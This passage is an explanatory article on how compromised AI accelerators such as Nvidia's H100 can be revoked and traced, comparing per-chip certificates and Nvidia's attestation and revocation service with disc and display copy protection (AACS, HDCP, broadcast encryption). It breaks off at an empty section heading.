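# Revoking and Tracing Compromised AI Chips: Lessons from Broadcast Encryption

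## What a compromised AI chip is and what revoking it means

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, are the best-known examples. Each H100 has its own secret number fused into the silicon, which it can use to prove to remote software that it is genuine. Revoking a chip means declaring that nobody should trust its secret any more. This declaration is usually an entry in a list or database, and by itself does not change how the chip's circuits work.

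Interest in revoking AI chips comes mainly from proposals to govern AI through its hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the usual argument that anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, whereas a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. High-end data-centre AI chips are also rare, making up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, by an estimate the paper cites. The paper describes chips that could help confirm their own location, keep a trustworthy count of the computing they have done, or slow down when a licence runs out. A licence here is a signed message that lets one chip do a limited amount of computing, not an export licence. Location checks and usage reports depend on a secret key inside the chip, while licences depend on the secret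 key of the issuer, which signs and renews them. Anyone who builds such a system has to plan for someone copying a key or stealing a chip.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

Public-key cryptography gives a device two matched numbers: a secret key that stays in the device and a public key that anyone can have. The device uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Computing the secret key from the public key would take more computing power than anyone has, so a valid signature shows that the signer had the secret key. It does not show who or what the signer was, because a signature made with a stolen copy of the key passes the same checks.

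A public key is a number that doesn't by itself show that it belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer therefore signs a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a given device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University, traces the chain of certificates on Nvidia's GPUs from the fused key up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs for itself. O'Gara and colleagues would add a registry that matches public keys with ownership records. They also want each chip to generate its own key pair. If a factory generates the key elsewhere and copies it into the chip, a second copy that could be lost or stolen exists until the factory deletes the original.

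Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its hardware. Nvidia signs its firmware, and a GPU in confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the operator of the data centre, will not start without valid signatures. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, explains why signatures are not enough. A signature shows that code is authentic, but authentic code may still have a flaw or be a version the maker has since revoked. A person who controls the host computer can also change the GPU's security settings. Attestation fills this gap by giving a remote party, the verifier, a signed statement from the chip about what it is and what software it runs. The GPU's statement contains its identity, short digital fingerprints of its firmware, and its current settings. The verifier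 compares the fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia and decides whether to trust the device.

An attacker could try to record a healthy chip's attestation and replay it later. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once, which the chip must include in its signed answer. Nonces also protect checks of whether a certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, part of its attestation documentation, includes a test that the nonce in a reply about a certificate's status matches the one in the request. Without that test, an attacker could send a "good" reply saved from before the revocation. The same document distinguishes a revoked certificate, which someone has decided to invalidate, from one that has expired on its preset date.

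### Stolen, copied or bypassed

The word "compromised" covers chips in quite different conditions, and what revocation can achieve varies with the condition.

A stolen or smuggled chip may still have a secret key and working protections, but the person holding it has no right to it. ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026) reports that six pallets of Nvidia hardware left Oakland for Fort Worth on 29 August 2026, on a truck identified as a food transport company's, and that investigators lost track of it in San Bernardino County. Smuggling can happen on a far larger scale. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 as part of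 a scheme to send them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The accused allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas to deceive auditors, and two men used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of them before a government inspection.

Attestation alone does not reveal that an intact chip is in the wrong hands, because everything in the signed statement is true. Somebody has to notice the loss, work out which certificates belong to the missing machines and ask for them to be revoked. In the Oakland case, the victim went to the police fifteen days after the truck left. Revocation can then exclude the chips from dealings with anyone who checks certificates, but it doesn't stop a buyer from running their own models on them in their own building.

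A cryptographic identity would still have helped the inspectors in the smuggling case. A sticker comes off with warm air, but a replica with no working chip cannot sign a fresh nonce. To answer, the smugglers would have had to relay each nonce to the real servers in China, adding a delay that an inspector can measure. Location checks rely on the same delay.

When a chip's key is copied, another device can impersonate the chip, while the original may sit untouched in its owner's rack. O'Gara and colleagues describe a case in which the owner does the copying. If the owner can read the key and load it onto a second chip that runs the same protocol, the second chip can stay in an approved country and respond to the location servers while the first computes somewhere else. Revocation is most useful against copied keys because all the copies share one identity. A revocation list is a published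 list of certificates that verifiers should reject, and a single entry on it is enough for anyone who consults the list to reject every copy. The original is rejected too, so if its owner was the victim of the leak, revocation leaves a legitimate customer with a chip that others no longer accept.

A leaker can also keep the key and distribute credentials derived from it (signatures, tokens or further keys), which can be shared without revealing the original key. This complicates tracing, which means finding the device that a leaked key or forged credential came from. A leaked key found in public matches one certificate, whereas a token may contain nothing that identifies the chip it came from.

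In a bypassed chip, the key may be safe, but some protection around it has failed. An owner might tamper with the meter on a licensed chip so that it undercounts, or get round the throttle that should slow the chip when its licence runs out. If the fault is in one firmware version, the maker can revoke that version, and verifiers can trust the chips again once their owners install the repaired one. A single chip that someone has opened and altered is harder to deal with. Verifiers can reject its certificate if they learn of the alteration, but its attestations may still look normal. Revocation also fails if the chip itself has to enforce it and the owner has disabled the part that does so.

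Estimates of how hard such attacks are depend on the assumed attacker. Gu, Valdez and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model excludes attempts to open the chip's package and probe the inside, which they consider technically challenging and likely to ruin the silicon. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that commercial protections typically cannot stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) applied this warning specifically to the H100. Nvidia built its protections for a cloud customer who distrusts the data centre's operator, but in chip governance the suspect is the chip's owner, who may have years to work and many chips to practise on, and can afford to ruin a few GPUs.

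### Distrust, refusal and disablement

The mildest remedy is for verifiers to stop trusting the chip. Nvidia's existing system supports this, in that the customer's software checks each certificate's status with an online Nvidia service before it accepts the GPU for confidential work. A hospital that rents a GPU to process patient records could withhold them if it learned of a revocation. The remedy affects only those who check, so a tenant who skips attestation or has no use for confidential computing can keep using the same GPU.

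Outsiders can also refuse the chip something it needs. A cloud service might decline to connect it, a developer might decline to send it an encrypted model, and the manufacturer might withhold firmware updates. Refusal has little effect on an owner who already has a model, working firmware and electricity, so several proposals deliberately make the chip depend on outsiders. In the design that CNAS sketched, a security module on each chip would block the chip from operating unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its licence.

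Disablement means that a chip stops computing or slows down, which revocation alone does not cause. In December 2024 CNAS wrote that no widely deployed technical solution could prevent an unauthorised actor from using an AI chip after export. It favoured research into licences that expire, which it distinguished from a remote off switch, an approach it did not advocate. A smuggler can block an off switch by unplugging the network cable, because the chip must receive a message to shut down. With expiring licences, the chip needs new licences to keep working, so disconnecting it hastens disablement, although any licences the owner has saved will still work unless they carry a date.

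Some designs would have the chip disable itself as soon as sensors detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues report that some commercial security modules already respond to tampering by deleting their keys, and they observe that deleting information is generally easier than destroying a function. Harsher ideas include blowing fuses that hold essential settings, or igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on the surface of the silicon. These responses protect against someone opening the chip, but not against a smuggler who leaves it closed.

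### Why a leaked chip key differs from a leaked film key

Engineers' longest experience of revoking keys in consumer devices comes from copy protection, where studios encrypt films and licensed players hold the keys to decrypt them. Much of the theory also comes from copy protection, including broadcast encryption, in which a sender encrypts one message so that all devices can read it except those the sender has revoked. Copy protection is a useful comparison for AI chips, but the two differ in an important way.

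A pirate who extracts one player's key can decrypt a film and post the result, and after that nobody needs the key to watch it. Revoking the key protects only the films that studios encrypt afterwards. This is forward-only revocation, in which the device loses access to later releases but keeps access to earlier ones.

Copying an H100's secret key onto a laptop gives a person no computing power. The key is valuable only because other people rely on it, for example when they record a chip as present in an approved country or send it confidential data. Each new use of the copied key requires another party to accept it, and that party can check a revocation list first. Forward-only revocation therefore recovers much more of the loss for a chip's identity than for a film.

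When the device itself is in the wrong hands, however, revoking an AI chip is less effective than revoking a disc player. A revoked disc player is of little use for new films, because the studios supply them and can lock the player out. A revoked AI chip can still multiply matrices unless its design makes it depend on something from outside that can be withheld, such as a licence.

Some leaks in the AI setting are like the leak of a film. If a forged attestation leads a developer to send model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to a machine that is not what it seems, the weights are ordinary data and later revocation cannot recover them. A software method for bypassing a chip's protections also spreads as easily as a film, whereas a method that involves drilling into the package has to succeed again on every chip. A leak of the issuer's signing key would do the most damage.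 In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, chips check that licences are genuine using a public key held in memory that nobody can modify. A thief with the matching secret key could write licences for all of those chips, and the issuer could not replace the public key because the memory that prevents owners from changing it also prevents the issuer from doing so.

### What a workable answer requires

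Each chip first needs its own key. If a thousand chips share a key, revoking it because of one thief also cuts off the owners of the other 999. Separate keys are little help, though, until someone detects that one has leaked, which is hard because copying a key leaves the original in place. The evidence may be indirect, such as the same identity responding from two cities within a minute. Tracing must then identify the right chip, even if the leaker gave out only credentials derived from its key.

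For an honest owner's chip to be trusted again after a repair, it needs renewal, meaning new keys or certificates that the old leak does not compromise. Renewal is difficult when the secret is permanently fused into the chip. Nvidia's GPUs partly avoid this problem by signing attestations with another key, which, according to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Changing the firmware can therefore produce a new signing key, but it does not change the fused secret, so it does not help if that secret leaked.

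Someone must also have the authority to decide which chips to revoke. A manufacturer can act quickly but has customers to please, and a government may have motives that foreign owners distrust. CNAS raised the possibility of requiring several parties, including both companies and governments, to agree before a licence is created. Whoever decides will sometimes be wrong, so the harm from cutting off legitimate chips has to be tolerable for their owners. Wrongly revoking a few hundred GPUs during a training run could halt the whole run, a much greater harm than an evening without a film player.

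## Disc and display copy protection: device keys, revocation and tracing

A disc player may never connect to a network. After it leaves the factory, nobody can send it a new key or ask it to prove anything, and it receives new data only from the discs its owner buys. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech (2002), in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, call such a device a stateless receiver. It has to work from its factory keys and the disc in the drive, with no memory of earlier discs, so the discs themselves have to carry revocation information. Blu-ray and HD DVD later used the paper's method, which was first presented in 2001.

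The method is a form of broadcast encryption. The studio encrypts the film once, under a random disc key. It puts a header in front of the film with several copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a key that one group of players holds. A player looks for a copy encrypted for a group it belongs to, recovers the disc key and plays the film. To revoke a player, the studio chooses groups that together include every player except that one.

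If all players shared one key, the header would need only one entry, but the studio could not exclude any single player. The older DVD system had this weakness, as Jin and Lotspiech (2007) note in *Renewable Traitor Tracing*. Giving each player only its own key would let the studio exclude any player, but a header for a billion players would need almost a billion entries. Useful designs therefore give each player several keys, some shared with many other players and some with few.

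### Revoking players in a tree of eight

Eight players, numbered 1 to 8, can be arranged as the leaves of a tree. Neighbours form the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the pairs form the fours 1–4 and 5–8, and the fours form the whole set. Counting each single player as a group, there are fifteen groups. Complete subtree, the simpler of the paper's two methods, gives each group its own random key. Player 3 stores the keys for the four groups it belongs to: 3 alone, 3–4, 1–4 and the whole set.

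Suppose pirates extract player 3's keys and build clones. The studio must stop using all four keys, because the clones have them. New discs carry the disc key encrypted under the keys for 1–2, for 4 and for 5–8. Every other player can open exactly one of these three entries, while player 3 and its clones can open none. If player 6's keys also leak, the studio must also stop using the key for 5–8, and the header needs four entries.

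The second method, subset difference, shortens the header by allowing groups of the form "this branch except that smaller branch inside it".

| Revoked players | Groups that receive the disc key: complete subtree | Groups that receive the disc key: subset difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1–2; 4; 5–8 | 1–8 except 3 |
| 3 and 6 | 1–2; 4; 5; 7–8 | 1–4 except 3; 5–8 except 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 1–2; 5–8 | 1–8 except 3–4 |

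Shorter headers require each player to have more keys. In the eight-player tree, each player now belongs to 17 groups instead of four, and in larger trees that number grows in proportion to the number of players. A player could not store billions of keys, so it stores a few values and computes the keys from them as needed.

The computation relies on a one-way function, which is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to reverse. For each branch, the licensing body picks a random value for the top junction. The function turns the value at each junction into a value for the left side, a value for the right side, and a key. The key at any point serves every player in the branch except those at or below that point. A player receives only the values for the points immediately off its own path from the top. For the whole tree, player 3 gets the values for 5–8, for 1–2 and for player 4.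 From the value for 5–8, it can compute the key for "everyone except 6". It cannot compute the key for "everyone except 3", which new discs will use if the studio revokes player 3. Counting the smaller branches, player 3 stores seven values, which give it all 17 of its keys.

With N players in the tree and r of them revoked, the costs are:

| | Complete subtree | Subset difference |
|---|---|---|
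| Entries in the header, at most | r log₂(N/r) | 2r − 1 |
| Keys or values in each player | log₂N + 1 | ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 |

In simulations with r randomly chosen revoked players, Naor and colleagues found that subset difference needed about 1.25r entries on average. For a tree with 2³¹ (about two billion) places and a thousand revoked players, complete subtree can need about 21,000 entries, while subset difference needs at most 1,999. However, subset difference requires each player to store 497 values instead of 32 keys. Its limit of 2r − 1 entries does not depend on the number of players sold. Revoking a whole branch also takes no more entries than revoking one player, as the pair 3–4 shows, so a studio could exclude all of one manufacturer's players with few entries if they shared a branch.

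### AACS and the leak of 2007

Eight companies, including Disney, IBM, Intel, Sony and Warner Brothers, founded the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) in July 2004 to protect high-definition discs. AACS calls the header a Media Key Block and the values inside a player its device keys. A player uses its device keys to compute a processing key, which opens one entry in the block, and then obtains the film's keys through several more steps. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), a later revision of the specification, still includes device keys, the Media Key Block and subset difference in its key management.

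The cryptographer Hal Finney described the tree in a 2007 mailing-list post, which a blog republished as *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'*. He believed each hardware player had its own leaf, while all copies of one brand of software player shared a leaf. Revoking a software player would therefore cut off all its users, which the designers could accept because users can easily install a new version.

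Revocation in AACS applied only to later discs because the Media Key Block was part of the disc. When the authority learned that a set of device keys had leaked, it could issue a new block that those keys could not open, but discs already pressed kept the old block.

In February 2007 Arnezami, a member of the Doom9 forum, extracted a processing key from an HD DVD player program and published it. The key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explained at the time that a processing key should have been much less valuable than a device key, and that on later discs a processing key would probably open only one or a few titles.

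The reason was that no players had yet been revoked. AACS had split its two billion places into 512 subtrees of about four million places each and applied subset difference inside each one. According to Finney, the designers left one leaf in each subtree empty and treated it as revoked, so that the method had something to exclude. The key for every leaf except the empty one then served all the players in that subtree. In Princeton CITP's *AACS* series, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that all existing discs seemed to list the same 512 processing keys. Each player could compute exactly one of them, and any one was enough to open a disc.

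The leaked key therefore narrowed the source only to about 0.2% of all possible players. Finney thought that only one of the 512 subtrees was in use, in which case the key ruled out no players in use. He also noted that the damage was limited because a copier still needed a number specific to each title. Ordinary users could not easily read this number from the disc, although people had begun to collect the numbers in online databases.

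AACS knew which software to revoke only because the attackers had made little effort to hide it, but the first discs with a new block were still not due until late May. Freedom to Tinker, the Princeton centre's blog, attributed much of the delay to the licence contract, which gave player makers ninety days' notice before a revocation. Early buyers confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked on the new discs. But days before the official release, SlySoft, an Antiguan company that sold copying software, updated its product to copy them. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it in reserve.

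Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) pointed out that pressing and shipping discs takes at least several weeks, whatever the contracts allow, while attackers can extract keys from several players in advance and release them one at a time. An earlier CITP post, *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*, argued that revocation achieves little if attackers can break each new version of a player within a few weeks, and guessed that they would need about three. In December 2007, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the CCC hackers' congress that SlySoft was breaking Media Key Blocks faster than AACS could update them.

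### Tracing when pirates share derived keys

Naor and colleagues had designed a way to trace leaks, but it requires a pirate decoder, which is a box or program that contains leaked keys. Investigators feed the decoder a header with the first entry replaced by a random number, then one with the first two replaced, and so on. At some point the decoder's success rate drops, and the last entry replaced must belong to a group that includes a leaker. Investigators split that group in two and repeat the test. They end up with either a single player, which they can revoke, or a set of groups whose keys the decoder lacks. If new discs use those groups, the decoder can't play them, even though investigators haven't learned whose keys it contains.

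Tracing can be slow when many people have pooled their keys. Jin and Lotspiech estimated in *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* (2009) that a decoder with the keys of 100 players could take 15 years to trace at a minute per test. If the pirates keep the decoder to themselves and publish only the keys it computes, such as Arnezami's processing key, investigators have no decoder to test.

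To trace a published key, investigators need different players to compute different keys, and a record of which players can compute which. In the eight-player tree, a leaked key that all eight players can compute does not narrow down the source. If the disc had used separate keys for players 1–4 and 5–8, the leak would have cut the suspects to four, and separate keys for each pair would have cut them to two. Felten thought it perfectly feasible for AACS to vary the processing keys from disc to disc. Arnezami would then have had to publish many keys, each of which would have narrowed the search. The drawback is a longer header. Jin and Lotspiech describe a conflict between revocation, which takes the least header space when many players share each key, and tracing, which is fastest when few do.

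Leakers can also exploit this conflict deliberately. Billet and Phan's *Traitors Collaborating in Public* (2009) describes an attack in which owners publish only those values from their players that many other players also hold. Each owner can see what is already public and add a missing piece, so they need not know or trust one another. The authority can respond by addressing only small groups, but this makes the header too long for players to process. Billet and Phan estimated that about a thousand contributors, each hidden among about a million users, could defeat AACS. The estimate seems to contain an arithmetical error. The paper gives the number of 21-byte entries that fit into a one-megabyte header as 2^11.6, or about 3,100, but the division gives almost 50,000. With the larger number, the same argument requires at least tens of thousands of contributors, each hidden among tens of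 thousands of players. The attack would then be much harder to organise, though still safe for those who take part.

AACS was designed to trace anonymous leaks by giving players different variants of the film itself. In an example from Jin and Lotspiech's 2007 paper, the studio picks 15 points in a film and records 16 slightly different versions of a two-second clip at each. Each player can decrypt only one version at each point. The studio uses 256 of the possible combinations, chosen so that any two differ at 14 or more of the 15 points, and assigns each player its own sequence of combinations over a series of 255 films. The scheme can distinguish more than four billion players and adds 450 seconds of video to each film. A pirated film, or the key to one version, narrows the search to the players that received that version, and a few films from a lone leaker can identify the player. Colluders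 can mix their versions, so investigators then need more films. Revocation also weakened tracing, because both used the same limited supply of variants, until AACS adopted a combined scheme by Jin and Lotspiech. The variants did not help in February 2007, when Felten had seen no disc that used them.

### Many decoders from one leak

Tracing that disables a decoder without identifying the leaker also lets a pirate release a series of decoders from one leak. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu call this pirate evolution. In the eight-player tree with complete-subtree keys, a pirate with player 6's keys first sells a decoder that contains only the key shared by all eight players. Investigators capture it and find that they can disable it by using separate keys for players 1–4 and 5–8 on new discs. The pirate then issues a second decoder with the key for 5–8, a third with the key for 5–6, and a fourth with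 player 6's own key. One leak has produced four generations of decoder, and the authority has had to obtain a copy of each, test it and change the discs.

Subset difference is more vulnerable because investigators merge groups again to keep the header short, which lets the pirate get more generations out of the remaining keys. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, in *Pirate Evolution* (2007), calculated that one leaked set of AACS keys could produce up to 31 generations, and that ten sets could produce more than 300.

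These are maximum figures for a tree with 2³¹ places. They assume that AACS has not yet revoked any players, so the pirate can begin with a key for the whole tree. They also assume that the ten leaked players sit in favourable positions, that the pirate uses their keys in the right order, and that investigators identify the leaker only by testing each decoder. If the discs already divided the players into 256 equal groups, the maximum would fall to 23 generations for each leaked set. With the 512 subtrees that Finney described, the same reasoning gives about 22, or 220 for ten leaks. Even at one new header a month, the authority would need 18 years to work through them.

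Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu also proved that a design in which each player has a single, unshared key is immune, because a pirate gets exactly one generation from each leaked key. For discs, this means returning to a header with an entry for every unrevoked player, which is impractical for billions of players.

### HDCP and its master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player or computer and a display, and lets each device check that the other has a licence. Each device has its own keys, and transmitters must reject any device on a revocation list, so HDCP appears to meet the basic requirement of a separate, revocable identity for each device. Its weakness was that the keys were mathematically related.

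*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg et al., 2001) describes the handshake. Each device has a public list of 40 bits, half of them ones, and a private list of 40 large numbers. When a player and a display connect, they exchange public lists. The player adds up its private numbers at the positions where the display's public list has a one, and the display does the same with the player's list. Both devices get the same total, which they use as their shared key.

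They match because the licensing authority computes every private list from a single secret table S, with 40 rows and 40 columns. If v is a device's public list and u is its private list, then u = Sv, with arithmetic modulo 2⁵⁶. Because this relation is linear, a device whose public list is a sum of other devices' public lists has a private list that is the same sum of their private lists. Each private list an attacker extracts gives 40 linear equations about the table. Forty devices give 1,600 equations for 1,600 unknown numbers, which a desktop computer can solve in seconds.

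The 40 public lists must be sufficiently independent. Crosby and colleagues found that a random set of 40 met this condition about 30% of the time, and a random set of 50 contained a suitable 40 in 99.9% of trials. An attacker could also check for independence in advance, since devices give their public lists to anyone who connects. The attacker could obtain the private lists without much difficulty, either by taking devices apart or by buying a licence, which provided 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

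Someone with the table can compute the private list for any public one, which makes the revocation list useless. The attacker can create new identities that are not on the list, or build a receiver that repeats each transmitter's own public list back to it and so has no fixed identity to revoke. Crosby and colleagues considered having the authority sign each public list. Signatures would prevent invented identities, but an attacker could still eavesdrop on any connection and clone any existing device. They recommended replacing the system with standard cryptography. HDCP's designers had created their own algorithms to keep the circuit under 10,000 logic gates, the basic units of a chip.

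The industry kept HDCP. Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found that the paper had not visibly changed Hollywood's plans in five years. In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online, and Intel soon confirmed it was real, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. An Intel spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said the company could use the key to generate working device keys. The spokesperson said HDCP would still be effective, because hundreds of licensees would keep using it and the law provided remedies against illicit devices. In Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, Felten agreed that mainstream manufacturers would probably keep their licences, but he considered HDCP finished as a security system. HDCP version 2, which Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) examines, is a separate protocol.

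### What carries over to AI chips

The lesson of HDCP applies unchanged to AI chips. If each chip generates its own random key pair, an attacker who extracts forty keys, or even forty thousand, learns nothing about any other chip's key. A certificate system still has a central secret, the manufacturer's signing key, but an attacker would have to steal it because it can't be computed from the keys of individual chips.

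The tracing problem also applies to AI chips if they share credentials. AACS gave each hardware player a unique set of device keys, but these were little help in tracing a leak once pirates published a key that millions of players could compute. An attestation signed with a chip's own key identifies that chip. If chips proved only that they belonged to an approved group, perhaps to protect their owners' privacy, a leaked group credential would be as hard to trace as Arnezami's key. Designers would then need to use an equivalent of the film variants from the start, such as credentials that differ slightly from chip to chip.

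Attackers can also hold keys in reserve against an online system. A smuggler with five extracted chip keys can use one until the manufacturer revokes it, then switch to the next. An online revocation list avoids the months of delay that contracts and disc pressing caused for AACS, but it still takes time to discover each leak.

The tree is needed mostly because disc players are offline. A verifier with a network connection can look up a single certificate, and an issuer can send each chip its own licence, so neither needs a header that works for every device. Giving each device its own unshared key would have made disc headers too large, but it adds almost nothing to a message with only one recipient. Pirate evolution and Billet and Phan's attack both rely on shared keys, so neither works when every chip has its own.

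Broadcast encryption becomes useful again if owners keep their chips disconnected, or if a developer wants to publish one encrypted file, such as a model or a firmware update, for all approved chips. The file's header would grow with the number of chips revoked rather than the number sold, and revoking a stolen shipment that filled one branch of the key tree would add only an entry or two. Revocation would protect only files published afterwards, as it did for discs.

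## Nvidia's per-chip certificates and revocation service

Nvidia already runs an online service that verifiers can use to check whether Nvidia has revoked the certificate of a particular GPU, such as an H100 or a newer Blackwell model. When the service opened in July 2023, it covered the H100 and its drivers and firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service's change log. In August 2024 Nvidia added NVSwitches, the chips that connect the GPUs inside a server.

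### From the fused key to Nvidia's root certificate

Each GPU has a secret device identity key fused into it. Gu and colleagues conclude that only a small security processor inside the GPU can read this key. The GPU uses the identity key to sign a certificate for its attestation key, which depends on the firmware and is used to sign the GPU's attestations.

A verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root:

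| Certificate | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | Nvidia's provisioner | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority named in the model certificate | Nvidia's driver |
| Model | Nvidia's root | Nvidia's driver |
| Root | Itself | The verifier's own copy |

The number of GPUs that stop being trusted depends on which certificate Nvidia revokes. Revoking a device identity certificate excludes one GPU. Revoking a provisioner certificate would exclude every GPU whose certificate that provisioner signed, and revoking a model certificate would presumably exclude a whole product line. This resembles revoking a branch of the disc-player tree, but the branches depend on how Nvidia organizes production. A truckload of stolen GPUs would make up a whole branch only by chance, so Nvidia would have to revoke them one by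 one. This is easy to do with an online database, provided Nvidia knows which certificates belong to the stolen GPUs.

The consequences of a leak also depend on which key leaked. The attestation certificate contains an identifier for the GPU's firmware, and Nvidia's software checks that this identifier matches the one in the signed report. A thief who copied an attestation key could forge reports only under that firmware's identifier, so verifiers that refused the identifier would reject the forgeries. But someone with the identity key could sign new certificates for any identifier. Nvidia would then have to revoke the device identity certificate, and no firmware update would restore trust in the GPU.

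Nvidia publishes little about the GPU's internals, so Gu and colleagues based their account on its patents, its open-source drivers and experiments on an H100 server. They could not determine which processor performs attestation because a 2023 Nvidia talk and the patents identify different ones. Users have to trust both processors anyway, so the answer makes little difference to security. The evidence for the five certificates is stronger because the team extracted them from a working system.

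### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a hospital rents an H100 and wants to check it before loading patient records. The hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's main processor encrypts so that the data centre's operator cannot read it. A verifier inside the virtual machine takes the following steps.

1. It collects the certificates from the GPU and the driver. Because an attacker might have tampered with the driver, the verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own.
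2. It checks each signature in the chain.
3. It asks Nvidia's status service whether anyone has revoked the certificates. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a public standard that websites' certificates have also used. Each query identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, and Nvidia signs the answer.
4. It sends the GPU a 32-byte nonce and gets back a report signed with the attestation key. The report identifies the driver and firmware versions, and it has 64 records, each with a digital fingerprint of a component or setting.
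5. It checks the report's signature, nonce and firmware identifier.
6. It downloads two reference files from Nvidia, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. These files list the acceptable fingerprints. Nvidia signs them too, and the verifier checks their certificates for revocation.
7. It compares the GPU's fingerprints with the reference values. If everything matches, the hospital can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

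The hospital can run the comparison itself, but the verifier described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still gets its status answers and reference files from Nvidia's cloud. The hospital can instead send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which performs the checks and returns a signed result. Intel (2026) describes a third arrangement, in which its Trust Authority service checks the server's main processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. Intel issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable.

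Nvidia can also control who uses these services. In 2025 it announced that the services would require an account key from 15 August. Intel's documentation from June 2026 still lists the key for the remote service as optional, but says that Nvidia may slow down requests without one.

A GPU can fail attestation without having been compromised. Nvidia warned customers about a feature that repairs a GPU by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the fingerprints in the attestation report, and drivers before version 550.127.05 treat the change as a mismatch. A regulator who revoked every GPU that failed a check would therefore revoke some that Nvidia's feature had repaired.

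A forged report signed with a copied key will pass verification until Nvidia revokes the certificate, because the verifier has no hardware fingerprint to tell the copy from the original. A genuine report also doesn't prove that the GPU is in the machine that forwards it. In 2025, this let researchers who had extracted an Intel server's key use attestations from GPUs in other machines.

### Good, revoked and unknown

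NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists three possible answers about a certificate: good, revoked and unknown. The OCSP standard defines them. "Good" means the certificate is not revoked, and a service may give this answer even for a serial number that the issuer has never used. "Unknown" means the service has no information about the certificate.

This distinction would matter if somebody stole a provisioner's signing key and made certificates for GPUs that do not exist. No revocation list would include these GPUs, as with HDCP's invented devices. Nvidia's service could detect them if it returned "good" only for certificates in its own records and "unknown" for all others. The standard permits this approach but does not require it, and Nvidia's documentation does not specify whether the company uses it.

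NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python software lists separate error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown certificate and a failed status query. In all three cases, the remote service returns an empty result. An attacker who blocks the status query can therefore stop a GPU from passing attestation but cannot get a revoked one accepted. Web browsers, by contrast, have generally loaded a page even when a status query went unanswered.

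Nvidia can revoke software as well as chips. Attestation results include a separate status for each of the GPU, driver and VBIOS certificates. If a driver has a security flaw, Nvidia can revoke the certificate of its reference file, and attestation will then fail on every GPU that runs that version. The troubleshooting guide advises users to switch to a version that Nvidia has not revoked.

If the revoked certificate is in the GPU's own chain, the guide advises users to give up the device and get another one. A user who rents the GPU can ask the cloud provider for another, but an owner has to buy a new one or persuade Nvidia that the revocation was a mistake. The guide seems to be written for renters, since elsewhere it tells users to seek help from "the machine owner".

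### Certificate hold and expiry

Certificate standards also allow a certificate authority to put a certificate on hold, a temporary revocation that the authority can lift or make permanent. If a certificate is on hold, Nvidia's software adds a warning to the attestation results.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK APIs*, attestation fails by default if the certificate of a driver or firmware reference file is on hold, but the verifier can change a setting to accept it. This setting, which applies only to reference files, is part of the older Python software that Nvidia is replacing with a C++ version. The page lists no equivalent setting for a GPU's own certificate.

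Holds could help govern AI chips. If a shipment of GPUs went missing, Nvidia could put their certificates on hold during the investigation and restore them if the rightful owner recovered the GPUs. Mistakenly holding a certificate would do less lasting damage than permanently revoking it, although the owner could still lose confidential-computing customers during the hold.

Revocation matters more for a GPU than for its software because the GPU's certificate effectively never expires. In a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, Intel shows the GPUs' certificates as valid until 31 December 9999, the date that certificate standards use for "no expiry". The certificates for the driver and VBIOS reference files in the same sample expire in late 2027. A data centre therefore has to update its software from time to time to keep passing attestation, but every GPU of that type can get the update.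 A particular GPU's identity remains valid indefinitely unless someone revokes it.

### How quickly a revocation takes effect

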